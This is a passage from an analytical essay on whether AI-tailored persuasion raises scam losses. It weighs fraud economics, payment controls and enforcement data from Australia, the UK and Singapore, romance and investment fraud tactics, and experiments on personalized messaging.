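Cheap conversations help fraudsters only with people who have replied, and getting replies may become the harder part. Herley assumed that the first message was practically free, but social media profiles and ads cost money. Gressel and colleagues heard that operators often set up profiles with IDs that cost $70 to $100 each. If each reply cost $5 in advertising in the earlier example, the threshold with AI would be about 0.27% instead of 0.025%. The fraudsters could still reach many more people than before, but they could no longer go a hundred times as far down the list.

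In February 2026, OpenAI also judged that how scammers find their targets plays a significant part in a scam's success, however much AI they use. It thought targeted ads were a key driver of engagement in the Indonesian case.

Fraudsters also compete for the same people. Two organizations that find the same viable person cannot both take all of that person's savings, so if every organization doubles its attempts, total losses should be less than twice as large, and each attempt should earn less on average. Herley allows for this, noting that rivals reduce the share of viable people left for others.

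More attempts could also make people warier. Someone who has dismissed ten friendly strangers will probably be quicker to dismiss the eleventh. People can now use AI to check suspicious messages too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as fraudsters were using it for scams. But that ratio is weak evidence of which side benefits more, because a single request by a fraudster can produce a message for thousands of people, while a request to check a message usually protects one.

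People would have to become much more wary before fraudsters gave up. In the example, 1% of the 100,000 people are viable. If each conversation costs $0.50, that share could fall by a factor of almost 40 before pursuing the group became unprofitable. A much smaller drop would prevent many losses, but it wouldn't stop fraudsters from sending messages.

For the same reason, wasting fraudsters' time may become a weaker defense. Herley proposed flooding them with decoys who reply but never pay, as hobbyists known as scambaiters already do. In the group of 10,000, about 10,500 convincing decoys would wipe out the profit if each failed conversation costs the fraudster $50. If it costs $0.50, it would take almost 2 million. But defenders could also use language models to play the decoys.

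The extraction stage may also limit how many people organizations can defraud, because it still depends on a few senior specialists. If software prepared ten times as many targets, these specialists could not handle them all unless the organizations hired more of them or automated their work too. The specialists might concentrate on the richest targets, in which case the number of victims would rise by much less than the number of conversations.

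### When tailored conversation is what spreads

Herley's model treats viability as fixed, so a person either will pay when pursued or won't. That is a reasonable simplification for one email with one story, but it rules out the view that AI also makes fraudsters more persuasive. If it does, some people who were not viable become viable, and d rises. The two views can be compared within the same equation by asking whether AI mainly lowers C or also raises d.

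As long as labor is expensive, a fraudster gains more from reducing the cost of conversations than from being more persuasive. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, of whom 1% are viable, pursuing the whole group at $50 per failure loses $2.95 million. Better persuasion that doubled the viable share to 2% would still leave a loss of $0.9 million, while cutting the cost per failure to $0.50 would turn the loss into a profit of $1.95 million.

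Once conversations are cheap, increasing the viable share becomes more profitable than cutting costs further. Halving the cost again, to $0.25, would add only about $25,000 to the profit, while doubling the viable share would add about $2 million. If AI first makes conversations cheap, fraudsters will then have a strong incentive to make them more persuasive. The reports from 2025 may therefore describe an early phase, in which groups were still making the easy cost cuts.

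Some writers who stress cost also expect AI to do more than extend fraudsters' reach. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a subtle, flexible scammer can fool far more people than one telling a story about a Nigerian king. They also expect fraudsters to tailor scams to individuals by combining language models with personal data from brokers. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, makes a similar prediction about people who felt safe because they would never fall for a crude scam. Sophisticated cons used to cost too much to try on them. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) expect automation to make a tailored email as cheap as a mass mailing.

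AI may let fraudsters hold tailored conversations with more people. Its effect on each person then depends on what that person would have received otherwise. In romance baiting, the alternative is usually a human operator who already asks about the target's family and work and writes every day. Replacing that operator with a model greatly reduces the cost but perhaps barely changes the personalization, so the view that AI mainly extends reach is strongest here. Many investment frauds rely instead on ads and staged group chats, where the same messages can be used on everyone who joins. For those targets, a patient private conversation would be new. If it made them more likely to pay than the staged chat did, AI would have made them more susceptible, even if the fraudsters had adopted it only to save labor.

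## The view that payments and enforcement limit losses more than persuasion does

A fraudster who has persuaded someone to send money still has to receive it and move it out of reach before a bank or the police can freeze it. If that is the hard part, then banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, online platforms and police largely determine how much people lose. A more persuasive fraudster, human or AI, would then convince more people to send money but would not collect much more of it.

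### Why stolen passwords were not enough

The best-developed version of this argument concerns the theft of bank passwords rather than investment or romance fraud. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Herley, who modeled the Nigerian emails, and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio argue that a stolen password is worth very little by itself, because a thief who gets into an account can't easily keep the money. US rules limit a customer's liability for a fraudulent transfer to $50, and banks can afford to cover the rest because they can reverse most such transfers.

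Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive a transfer and pass it on. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule who thinks this is a work-from-home job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief $8,100 by a wire transfer that no one can reverse. When the bank discovers the theft, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The account holder has lost nothing, and the mule is in debt for the $8,100 that went to the thief.

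Criminals had far more stolen passwords than mules to move the money. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, while most mules handled only one transfer. Cisco, the network equipment company, estimated that there could be 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Sellers asked for no more than about 5% of an account's balance for its password, which suggests that emptying the account was the more valuable skill. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, called mule recruitment the "true bottleneck in online fraud".

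Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to passwords stolen from US consumers. It changes for romance and investment fraud, because the victim makes the payment herself and the bank has much weaker grounds for reversing it. Like a mule, she has been talked into sending money that she cannot get back. For password thieves too, the bottleneck was persuading someone to send money, which they did with a false story about a job. On this reading, the bottleneck argument supports the importance of persuasion almost as much as that of payment controls. An AI model that tells such stories well could also recruit mules.

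Fraudsters who take bank transfers still need mules, because banks freeze accounts once they discover that the accounts are used for fraud. Banks can find more of these accounts by pooling information. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which police gave banks the details of scam-linked accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

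### What cryptocurrency changes

A cryptocurrency transfer does much of what a money mule used to do. It is irreversible, can be hard to trace to a person, and doesn't need a bank between the sender and the recipient. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment losses reported to IC3 in 2025, so the mule bottleneck applies to only a small part of investment fraud in the United States.

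But most victims keep their savings in a bank. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, scammers tell victims to open a cryptocurrency account, fund it from their bank, buy cryptocurrency and then send it on. The victim's bank and the exchange can each refuse or delay a step. The fraudsters also have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money to spend it in ordinary shops. Cryptocurrency has therefore mostly changed where the money can be stopped.

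Machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency let victims avoid some of these checks. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) reports that Australia had about 20 of them in 2019 and more than 2,000 in 2026. The country's financial intelligence agency estimated that 85% of the heaviest users were scam victims acting under instruction or people moving money for criminals. It imposed a A$5,000 limit on cash deposits and withdrawals and required scam warnings. In Tasmania, all of the top 15 users were scam victims. They had lost A$2.5 million in total, but only about A$900,000 went through the machines. Even for the heaviest users, a strict limit on the machines would have left open the channels that carried most of the money.

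### What happened in three countries

If payment controls and enforcement matter most, losses should fall where these become stricter, even while AI improves. Australia, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tightened their controls between 2022 and 2026. The table gives each country's total scam losses and the most recent annual change for investment and romance fraud. The British figures come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and cover only frauds in which victims made the payment themselves.

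| | All losses, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Investment fraud, 2024 to 2025 | Romance fraud, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$3.1 billion | A$2.7 billion | A$2.0 billion | A$2.2 billion | A$945m to A$838m (−11%) | A$157m to A$140m (−11%) |
| United Kingdom | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m | £158m to £221m (+40%) | £32m to £39m (+23%) |
| Singapore | S$661m | S$652m | S$1,112m | S$913m | S$321m to S$336m (+5%) | S$28m to S$25m (−10%) |

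The most encouraging evidence for this view comes from Australia. Scam losses there fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, even though those were the first two years in which fraudsters could use ChatGPT. The government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to coordinate banks, telecommunications companies, platforms and police. Telecommunications companies were also blocking scam calls and texts under an industry code.

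AI may still have raised losses above what they would otherwise have been. If the controls had halved losses while AI increased them by 30%, losses would have fallen by 35%, because 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. Controls that cut losses by 35% would have produced the same fall if AI had no effect. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish these cases, and other things changed too, including public awareness and the appeal of cryptocurrency as an investment.

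The Australian figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. Investment and romance losses fell by A$124 million in total, but losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million, so part of the fall may come from agencies or banks classifying the same frauds differently. The combined data also show a fall in romance losses, while reports to Scamwatch, the public reporting service, show a rise of 21.8%, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Understand how criminals exploit online relationships and inflict heartache*. Australia's main new law, the Scams Prevention Framework, cannot explain any improvement either. Parliament passed it in February 2025, but more than a year later the Financial Rights Legal Centre complained in *Wrong direction Australians robbed of $2.2 billion in 2025 by scam crime* that it was still "gathering dust".

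Singapore took some of the toughest measures. In July 2025, police gained the power to restrict the bank accounts of victims who refuse to believe they are dealing with a scammer. In October, the authorities began limiting known mules' access to banking and new phone lines, and from the end of December, courts could sentence mules and scammers to caning. Total losses fell by 18% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, they were 18% lower than a year earlier, with investment losses down 5% and losses to "internet love scams" down 31%. Cryptocurrency losses fell by 43%, and the police think their new tracing team and public education may have helped.

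However, a few very large cases account for much of the change in Singapore's total losses. Four cases made up S$237.9 million of the losses in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). That is more than the S$199 million by which total losses fell the next year. In 2025, the number of investment fraud cases fell by 20%, while the average loss rose from about S$47,000 to S$61,600. Perhaps the controls stopped more of the small frauds than of the large ones, or perhaps fraudsters concentrated on richer people.

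The police also revise their figures upward as they reclassify cases. They first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million and later at S$522.4 million, as The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reports. The figure for the first half of 2025 rose from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. Police compared their first estimate for the first half of 2026, S$410.6 million, with the revised 2025 figure, which gives a fall of 18%. The fall will be 10% if the 2026 estimate rises by the same proportion as the 2025 figure did, and losses will have increased if it rises by the same proportion as the 2024 figure did.

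### Where British controls worked and where they didn't

The British figures allow a better comparison because the same banks faced several kinds of fraud in the same years. In some, the victim tries to pay a genuine recipient, such as a builder or her own bank, but a criminal diverts the money. In others, including investment and romance fraud, she pays the person or company she intended to, but that recipient is fraudulent.

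Controls such as checking the recipient's name against the account number work best against diverted payments. Losses to criminals posing as the police or the victim's bank fell from £109.8 million in 2022 to £55.5 million in 2025. Better AI should have helped these criminals too, since they also depend on sounding convincing. UK Finance thinks public information and warnings during payment probably caused the decline. But investment fraud losses almost doubled over the same period, from £114.1 million to £221.5 million.

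UK Finance attributes the difference to what the victim believes. Checking the recipient's name doesn't help when the name is correct, and someone who trusts the recipient will probably ignore a warning. Investment frauds also tend to start with small payments that look normal to a bank, and romance fraud victims make an average of 9.7 payments each. This supports the view that payment controls can reduce losses, but it also shows that they are least effective against the frauds that rely most on persuasion.

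Some criminals may also have moved from bank impersonation to investment fraud because banks had made impersonation harder. In that case, the rise in investment losses would partly be a side effect of successful controls. The rise also partly reflects older fraud. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, which can be years after the first payment, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier.

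In October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. The rule covers payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts, if the victim claims within 13 months. In the first year, firms returned 88% of the losses it covered. Reimbursement helps victims greatly, but it does not reduce the losses in the table, which include money that victims later get back. The rule might have increased recorded losses by giving more people a reason to report.

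The rule gives firms a reason to stop domestic payments, but it does not cover payments abroad. Victims' international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. The larger increase came in 2024, when the rule was in force for only the last three months, so it is unclear whether fraudsters were avoiding the rule. They may have switched to foreign accounts in anticipation of it or for other reasons.

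The same publication reports that BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Losses rose by only 19%. If the two figures covered the same attempts, the average loss per attempt would have fallen by about a quarter, which would be consistent with scammers reaching more people while controls grew stronger. But BioCatch can count only the attempts it detects, so better detection would also raise the count.

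### Telling victims before they pay more

Police can also intervene while a fraud is under way. Under Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI identifies people who are sending money to cryptocurrency investment frauds and tells them so. In 2025, it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates the notifications saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each.

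IC3's account of the operation does not explain how the FBI made this estimate. Its examples suggest the savings include money victims were planning to send. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account, another to sell her house and invest $500,000, and a third to borrow $400,000. Counting these sums in full assumes the victims would otherwise have sent the money, but a lender might have refused the loan, or a relative might have stepped in. Some victims may also have kept paying after the FBI's call. But the estimate could also be too low, because victims often pay more than they planned.

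Other agencies' estimates of prevented losses have similar problems. The National Anti-Scam Centre estimates that having scam websites removed prevented A$89.4 million in losses, based on the average loss per website that people reported. But by the time victims report a site, it may have taken most of the money it ever would, and fraudsters can replace it for a few hundred dollars. In June 2026, Singapore's police and cryptocurrency exchanges found more than 130 victims by analyzing transactions. The Singapore Police Force's *Third joint operation by police and cryptocurrency exchanges* (2026) estimates that the operation prevented more than S$2.9 million in potential losses, or roughly S$22,000 per victim, far less than the FBI's average.

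The FBI could measure the effect of its calls to victims quite well. It presumably cannot call every victim on the same day, so it could randomize the order of the calls and compare how much people lose before and after they are called. This would not lengthen the average wait.

Operation Level Up also isn't purely a test of payments against persuasion, because it works by changing what victims believe. Victims who trust a fraudster more, whether or not AI helped earn that trust, might be harder for an FBI agent to convince. By February 2026, Singapore's police had issued 12 orders restricting the accounts of people who still believed scammers after officers had spoken to them.

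Banks could likewise test warnings and delays by randomly assigning them to customers who are making risky payments. No published trial of this kind seems to have measured how much money customers lost. Counting only canceled payments would make almost any warning look effective, because someone who cancels a payment may make it elsewhere the next day. A trial would therefore have to follow customers for months and across several banks.

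A delay might help by giving other people time to intervene, whatever the bank does. The National Anti-Scam Centre describes a woman called Lisa, whose online boyfriend asked her for US$500 to recover his passport and then US$2,000 for a plane ticket. She was going to pay but did not know how to make an overseas transfer. While she was looking into it, she told a friend, who was suspicious and sent her a checklist of the signs of romance fraud. Lisa never paid. Her case illustrates how a delay can help, although an agency naturally chooses stories with a good ending.

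### What a payment limit could hide

If payments limit losses, AI could be making people more susceptible without losses rising. In a hypothetical example, victims are willing to send fraudsters $150 million a year, but the fraudsters can receive and launder only $100 million. If AI doubles what victims are willing to send to $300 million, losses stay at $100 million. If the fraudsters then find a new payment channel that lets them receive and launder $400 million, losses jump to $300 million. Observers would probably blame the new channel, although without AI losses would have risen only to $150 million.

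In practice, most controls probably block a share of payments rather than cap total losses. If banks block 40% of the money victims try to send, doubling the attempted payments also doubles the losses. Losses then equal the amount victims try to send multiplied by the share that gets through, so neither persuasion nor payment controls limit losses more in general. Fraudsters would gain from better AI unless controls blocked every payment.

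The staffing of fraud organizations suggests that the limit on romance baiting is closer to a filter than a ceiling. Florêncio and Herley inferred a ceiling from the glut of cheap passwords that thieves could not use. If romance baiting had a similar ceiling, organizations should have many persuaded victims whose money they cannot collect, and little reason to look for more. Yet nearly all the staff in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. That would be a strange use of labor if laundering were the main constraint. However, the organization may pay outsiders to launder its money, and a count of its staff would not include them.

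Fraudsters also adapt to controls and enforcement. In Singapore, investment fraud victims have begun handing over cash and valuables in person, which avoids the banks' checks on transfers. Fortune reported that after authorities in Myanmar destroyed much of one large compound, many of its operations moved and new sites opened immediately. Adapting takes time and money, so controls can reduce losses without ending them. For example, far fewer victims can hand gold to a courier in a day than can transfer money to a bank account.

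People who work on payment controls may still think AI matters. Ruth Ray, who leads UK Finance's work on economic crime, said AI makes investment fraud easier by making communications "more sophisticated" and fake businesses look legitimate, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. UK Finance represents banks, which have to reimburse victims and want technology companies to share the cost, so it has an interest in stressing what happens before the payment.

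### Where the three views disagree

The three views are compatible to some extent, because a fraudster needs to reach people, persuade them and collect their money. Which one best explains the effect of AI personalization depends on six questions:

- Did fraudsters already tailor their approach by hand? If so, a model may only do the same work more cheaply.
- Does tailoring a message to its reader make it more persuasive than an equally fluent message that everyone receives?
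- Does any such advantage carry over to fraud? Someone who changes an opinion or clicks on a link after reading a tailored message may still refuse to send a stranger their savings.
- Can fraudsters use AI to pick out in advance the people who will pay?
- Are people who have already lost money more likely to lose it again, and if they are, is it because of something about them or because fraudsters keep and sell their details?
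- Do reported losses show a change that AI explains better than a growing number of attempts, easier payments or more complete reporting?

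## Which fraud tactics depend on knowing the target

AI personalization can improve only the fraud tactics that use knowledge of the target. A deadline or a fake profit can work on someone the fraudster knows nothing about, but pretending to share a target's love of golf requires knowing about it. How much AI personalization can add therefore depends on which tactics get people to pay, and on how well fraudsters were already tailoring them by hand.

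### Accounts of why people pay

The most widely used model of romance fraud comes from *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), which is based on interviews with 20 people, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000. In the model, someone hoping to find an ideal partner comes across a profile that seems to offer one. The criminal then "grooms" them with constant messages and encourages them to confide their secrets. The criminal first asks for either a small gift, to test their willingness, or help in a sudden crisis. The requests continue until the money runs out or someone, usually the police, tells the victim about the fraud. Some victims then return to the same fraudster or are deceived by a new one.

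All 20 people had found the profile attractive. The difference between those who went on to pay and those who didn't emerged during grooming. One man recognized a fraud after two weeks, when his supposed partner asked for money during a business trip to Nigeria. It became clear during his interview that a second fraudster, who had waited more than a year before asking for anything, was still deceiving him. Whitty infers that a skillful groomer can succeed even with someone who knows about the fraud. But the second fraudster may just have been more patient, which doesn't require knowing anything about the target.

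Research on other frauds puts more weight on strong desires. The marketing scholars Langenderfer and Shimp proposed that when an offer appeals to a basic desire such as greed, the people who want the reward most will focus on it and miss the signs of deception. They did not test this theory of "visceral influence", and Whitty's interviewees fit it only partly. Many checked the story and asked for evidence, and the criminals sent boarding passes and official-looking letters. When one victim questioned why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, the criminal added a Nigerian ambassador to the story.

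University of Exeter psychologists reached similar conclusions about desire in *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report for Britain's consumer regulator, the Office of Fair Trading. Its summary, which Schneier (2009) quotes in *The Psychology of Being Scammed*, adds that scammers imitate official institutions and reputable businesses because people tend to obey authorities. Whitty's interviewees encountered invented generals, diplomats and lawyers.

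Other tactics exploit what the victim has already done. Someone who has made a small payment may agree to a larger one to stay consistent, and someone who has lost a lot may pay a little more so that the earlier payments won't have been for nothing. Whitty adds the near win, a term from gambling research. For example, a victim pays for a plane ticket, and the supposed partner then claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport. The victim believes they nearly met, so another payment seems worthwhile.

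*Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* (Kieffer and Mottola, 2016) emphasizes promises of wealth, scarcity, credible-looking sources, the apparent approval of other investors, and small favors that the target feels obliged to return. The evidence for scarcity includes a 1975 experiment in which people found cookies more attractive when the jar held two than when it held ten. In a survey of Americans aged 40 and over, 30% found it appealing to read that an investment had made hundreds of people extremely wealthy. Everyone saw the same sentence, so a fraudster can interest many people without knowing anything about them. But people who find a sentence appealing may still be far from sending money.

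The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) reports how often fraudsters used 13 tactics on the phone. Law enforcement agencies had taken over the phone lines of elderly victims, and investigators posed as the victims and recorded the callers. The 128 transcripts covered seven types of fraud and contained 1,103 uses of the tactics. Promises of wealth (248 uses) and claims of scarcity (168) made up 38% of the total. Profiling, which means asking personal questions to find out what moves the target, made up less than 5% (52).

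That count probably understates how much profiling matters, because the answer to one question can shape everything the fraudster says afterwards. A tactic's frequency also doesn't show how well it works. The listener on these calls was an investigator who was never going to pay, and home shopping channels use most of the same tactics.

### Sorting the tactics

The table separates tactics that use information about the target from those that can work without it. The last column is inferred from how each tactic works, not measured in experiments.

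| Tactic | Information it uses | What a model could add to a competent operator |
|---|---|---|
| Matched persona | Age, marital status, children, job | A more detailed and consistent life story, though a few stock personas may do nearly as well |
| Mirrored interests and values | What the target posts and says | Knowledge of almost any hobby or faith, and better recall |
| Timing around grief, debt or a windfall | Recent events in the target's life | Noticing hints across many conversations at once |
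| Request sized to savings | Income, property, savings | A better first estimate, where the operator has not simply asked |
| Answers to the target's doubts | The particular objection | A fast, fluent reply in the target's language |
| Fake gains | None | Almost nothing, because the website displays them |
| Early withdrawals | None | Almost nothing, because the payout itself persuades |
| Deadlines | None | Smoother wording |
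| Secrecy | None | Little, except a tailored reason to distrust a particular relative |
| Invented fees | Only the balance on the fake platform | A more plausible explanation |
| Sunk costs | Only what the victim has paid | Reminders of the plans that the money was meant to fund |

Most of the tactics in the lower half of the table belong to the extraction stage, and a model seems to add little to them. Those in the upper half mostly belong to the trust stage, but even they may need less information than the table suggests.

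The same persona can suit many targets. A survivor of a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues about playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The organization chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details and would assume that she wasn't after their money. Whitty also found stock characters, such as the widowed businessman with a child. Her interviewees saw these characters as ideal for them personally, sometimes by inferring details that a sparse profile left out. This fits communication researcher Joseph Walther's theory that people tend to idealize those they know only online, which would mean that targets do some of the tailoring themselves.

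A fraudster can also find out what someone can afford by asking directly or by trial and error. One of Whitty's interviewees, whom she calls Fiona, told a fraudster that she dreamed of living in France, and he asked how much money she had. He offered to marry her, put in the same amount and move there with her. After about a month of grooming he invented a crisis, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. Another fraudster asked a victim for about £2,000 for an airfare, and the victim said he didn't have that much and paid half. Fiona's fraudster knew roughly how much to ask for, which made a large difference to what she could lose in one weekend, but he found that out by asking her.

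Good timing can similarly come from knowledge, luck or patience. Kieffer and Mottola point to enforcement cases suggesting that people are vulnerable when they have to decide what to do with an inheritance, the proceeds of a house sale or a retirement account. A fraudster who knew about an inheritance could make contact that week. One who contacts enough people will reach some of them at such a moment by chance, and one who chats with a target for months can wait for such a moment.

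Secrecy often requires no effort from the fraudster. The University of Exeter's *Email is an increasingly common method of sending scams*, an account of the same research as the 2009 report, notes that victims often keep their decision to respond private, even from family and friends. When other people do find out, their warnings may fail. Most of Whitty's interviewees said they had dismissed a friend or relative's warning that they were being duped.

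A model might therefore help an operator most with answering doubts. A reply to a daughter's specific warning, or to a question about Nigerian airlines, has to fit what the target has just said. No script can anticipate every objection, and an operator handling several chats in a second language may answer badly. The criminals described in Whitty's interviews managed without a model, but she heard mostly from people whose doubts they had answered well enough.

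### Tailoring by hand

The recorded phone calls show that fraudsters were using personal information long before language models. In many of them, the fraudster exploited something the target had said in an earlier conversation. One criminal told the researchers that he spent the first 15 minutes of every call with a particular victim praying with her, because he had learned that she left all her decisions to God. Investment fraudsters typically had several long conversations with a target and spent much of that time discussing the target's personal life.

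Lottery fraudsters asked fewer questions and talked mostly about the prize. The NASD Investor Education Foundation explains this by arguing that well-chosen targets are already inclined to respond, so fraudsters can save the effort of tailoring. Some of what the study calls customizing is only a different standard pitch for each type of victim. Offering lottery prizes to elderly widows is closer to microtargeting than to strict personalization, such as praying with one woman because of what she had said.

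The training materials of romance-baiting organizations include both tactics that depend on knowing the target and generic ones. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyzes 26 leaked manuals, ranging from a few pages to more than 200, that circulated on Telegram. The manuals tell operators to adapt the persona's marital history to the target's age and situation, and to talk about children and family life with someone who doesn't respond to romance. They also recommend adopting the target's dreams and then making them more expensive, for example by talking about buying a Porsche together when the target hopes for a Honda. Operators can use other material on anyone, such as the manuals' ready-made romantic lines and background knowledge about wine, classical music and golf.

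The manuals show what organizations wanted their staff to do, which may differ from what happened in the chats. Most are aimed at Chinese victims. It is not known when any of them were written, so they cannot establish on their own that this tailoring came before AI. Asyalı and colleagues suggest testing their analysis against real conversations between scammers and victims.

Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole fraud tell operators to collect the same five facts: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. At least three of these help indicate wealth. A trafficked worker gave Gressel and colleagues a longer list, which operators also used first to screen people. They dropped the poor and the skeptical, as well as those who replied rarely or did not warm to them. The list also included hobbies and the target's daily schedule, which are of little use for estimating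 wealth but became useful later, when operators mirrored the target's interests and made themselves part of the target's day.

The same worker described extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value" and in the Enneagram, a popular scheme that sorts people into nine personality types. Psychologists have found little support for the Enneagram, so it probably didn't help anyone defraud people. But the training shows that the organization thought it worth paying to teach staff to adapt their approach to different people.

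### What the target would have received otherwise

If tailoring makes people more likely to pay, AI should increase that likelihood less in romance baiting, where operators already tailor their messages by hand, than in frauds that showed everyone the same advertisement because tailoring was too expensive.

In an invented example, 1% of people pay after a generic message, 2% after a tailored conversation with a human scammer, and 2.2% after one with an AI model. AI then raises the chance of paying by 0.2 percentage points for someone a human scammer would have talked to anyway, and by 1.2 points for someone who would otherwise have received only the generic message.

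The larger rise in susceptibility may not bring in more money. If a romance-baiting victim loses $100,000 on average and a victim of an advertised investment loses $5,000, the 0.2-point rise brings in an extra $200 per person approached, and the 1.2-point rise only $60. A fraud organization might therefore work hardest on improving romance-baiting conversations, which were already tailored, even though AI would increase susceptibility to advertised investments more.

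Personalization would also explain only part of the 1.2 points. A private conversation provides a sympathetic listener, quick answers and daily contact, and some of these could persuade people without using any knowledge of them.

Investment frauds that begin with an advertisement don't stay generic for long either. *Scam Empire*, an investigation by the Swedish digital forensics nonprofit Qurium, describes call centers that found their victims through social media ads. One network took $247 million from 27,000 people in 30 countries between 2021 and 2024, or about $9,100 each, which is easily enough to pay for phone calls. According to Qurium's *The Milking*, an enrollment agent dealt with anyone who applied to take part in the "investment opportunity", so the victims of these call centers did talk to a person. The generic baseline fits the far larger number of people who saw an advertisement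 and never signed up, and frauds that take too little from each victim to pay for a call.

The leaked material behind these investigations includes more than 20,000 hours of calls between agents and victims. If researchers could match the calls to deposits, they could check whether agents who used more personal details took more money. The result would be hard to interpret, because agents probably spend more time getting to know the people who are already paying. Comparing agents who received similar new targets would reduce that problem.

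### How good the human tailoring is

Romance-baiting operators may not tailor well, which would weaken the argument that AI has less to add there. The worker who learned about the Enneagram also said that operators had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste". Many operators are trafficking victims who work under quotas and threats, often in a language they don't speak. Beyond avoiding punishment, they have little reason to care whether a target feels understood. A model that remembers the name of a target's late husband and responds to what she wrote about him could be much better than a tired operator working from a script. In the invented example, the human rate might then be 1.2% instead of 2%, and AI would add one percentage point in romance baiting too.

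This objection is plausible, but operators don't work alone. Managers refine the scripts, and senior specialists take over before the large requests begin. Selection also makes up for poor tailoring. If a script appeals to one person in 50, the organization can drop the other 49 and seem well matched to the one who remains. A better conversationalist might add little, because that person was already responding to the script.

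AI personalization could make more difference with people whom operators now abandon. Someone who has savings but finds the scripted messages cold, or keeps raising doubts the operator can't answer, currently escapes early. If a model's messages persuaded some of these people, they would be more susceptible than they are now. A study that followed only the targets whom operators normally keep would miss this effect.

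The human baseline has also changed in organizations whose operators draft their replies with ChatGPT. Comparing a newer model with an unaided operator would exaggerate what full automation adds there, but using an operator who has ChatGPT as the baseline would miss what AI had already contributed. To measure the whole effect, a researcher would need to test an operator working from a script, the same operator with a model's help, and the model alone.

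## Whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive

Fraudsters' habits don't prove that tailoring makes a message more persuasive, though fraudsters evidently think it does. Experiments on advertising, health advice, charity appeals and political argument provide better evidence. When tailoring is the only difference between two groups, it usually has a small effect or none that researchers can detect. The large effects that people often quote come mostly from comparisons in which something else differed too.

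### Messages written for a profile

Most early work tested microtargeting. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook ad campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. They guessed how extraverted or open to new experiences users were from the pages those users had "liked", and wrote ads to suit each group. Ads that matched the audience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

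Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected the next year that these were not true randomized experiments. Facebook's software chooses which members of an audience see an ad, favoring those it predicts are likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the extraverted ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the introverted one.

Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because a message meant for someone else may put people off. If a generic ad sells 100 bottles of shampoo, a matched ad 105 and a mismatched ad 80, the matched ad beats the mismatched one by 31% but the generic one by only 5%. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested charity appeals written by people and language models, appeals tailored to the wrong demographic group consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones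 in one study but not in another.

Tailoring has been studied for longer in health advice. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health materials tailored to the reader. The correlation between tailoring and healthier behavior was 0.074, or a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. The effect is real but small, and some of the studies compared tailored material with no material at all.

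Language models made it easy to write a different message for each person. *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles. Participants found these more persuasive than messages that did not match, and some were willing to pay more for the product. *The Persuasive Effects of Political Microtargeting in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found a small advantage for political ads that matched readers' personalities.

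Much of this evidence is people's ratings of how persuasive a message is, and someone can find a message persuasive without changing their mind. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, measured opinions instead. They gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of some of their 8,587 participants and had it write each of them a message about a political issue. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped.

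### Debates with GPT-4

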